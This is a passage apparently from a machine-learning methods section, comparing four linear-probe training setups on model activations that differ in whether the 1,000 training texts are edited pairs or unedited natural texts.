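| One member from each of the 1,000 pairs, half of them positive | Ordinary logistic regression on single activations |
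| 1,000 natural texts that nobody edited, half of them positive | Ordinary logistic regression on single activations |

Every training set contains 1,000 texts. The first two probes differ only in whether the fit uses the pairing. The second and third both train on texts from the same collection of pairs, but only the second's training set includes each context with both labels. The third and fourth differ in whether their training texts come from editing. All four should be tested on unpaired texts from a new source, because that is how most people would use them.
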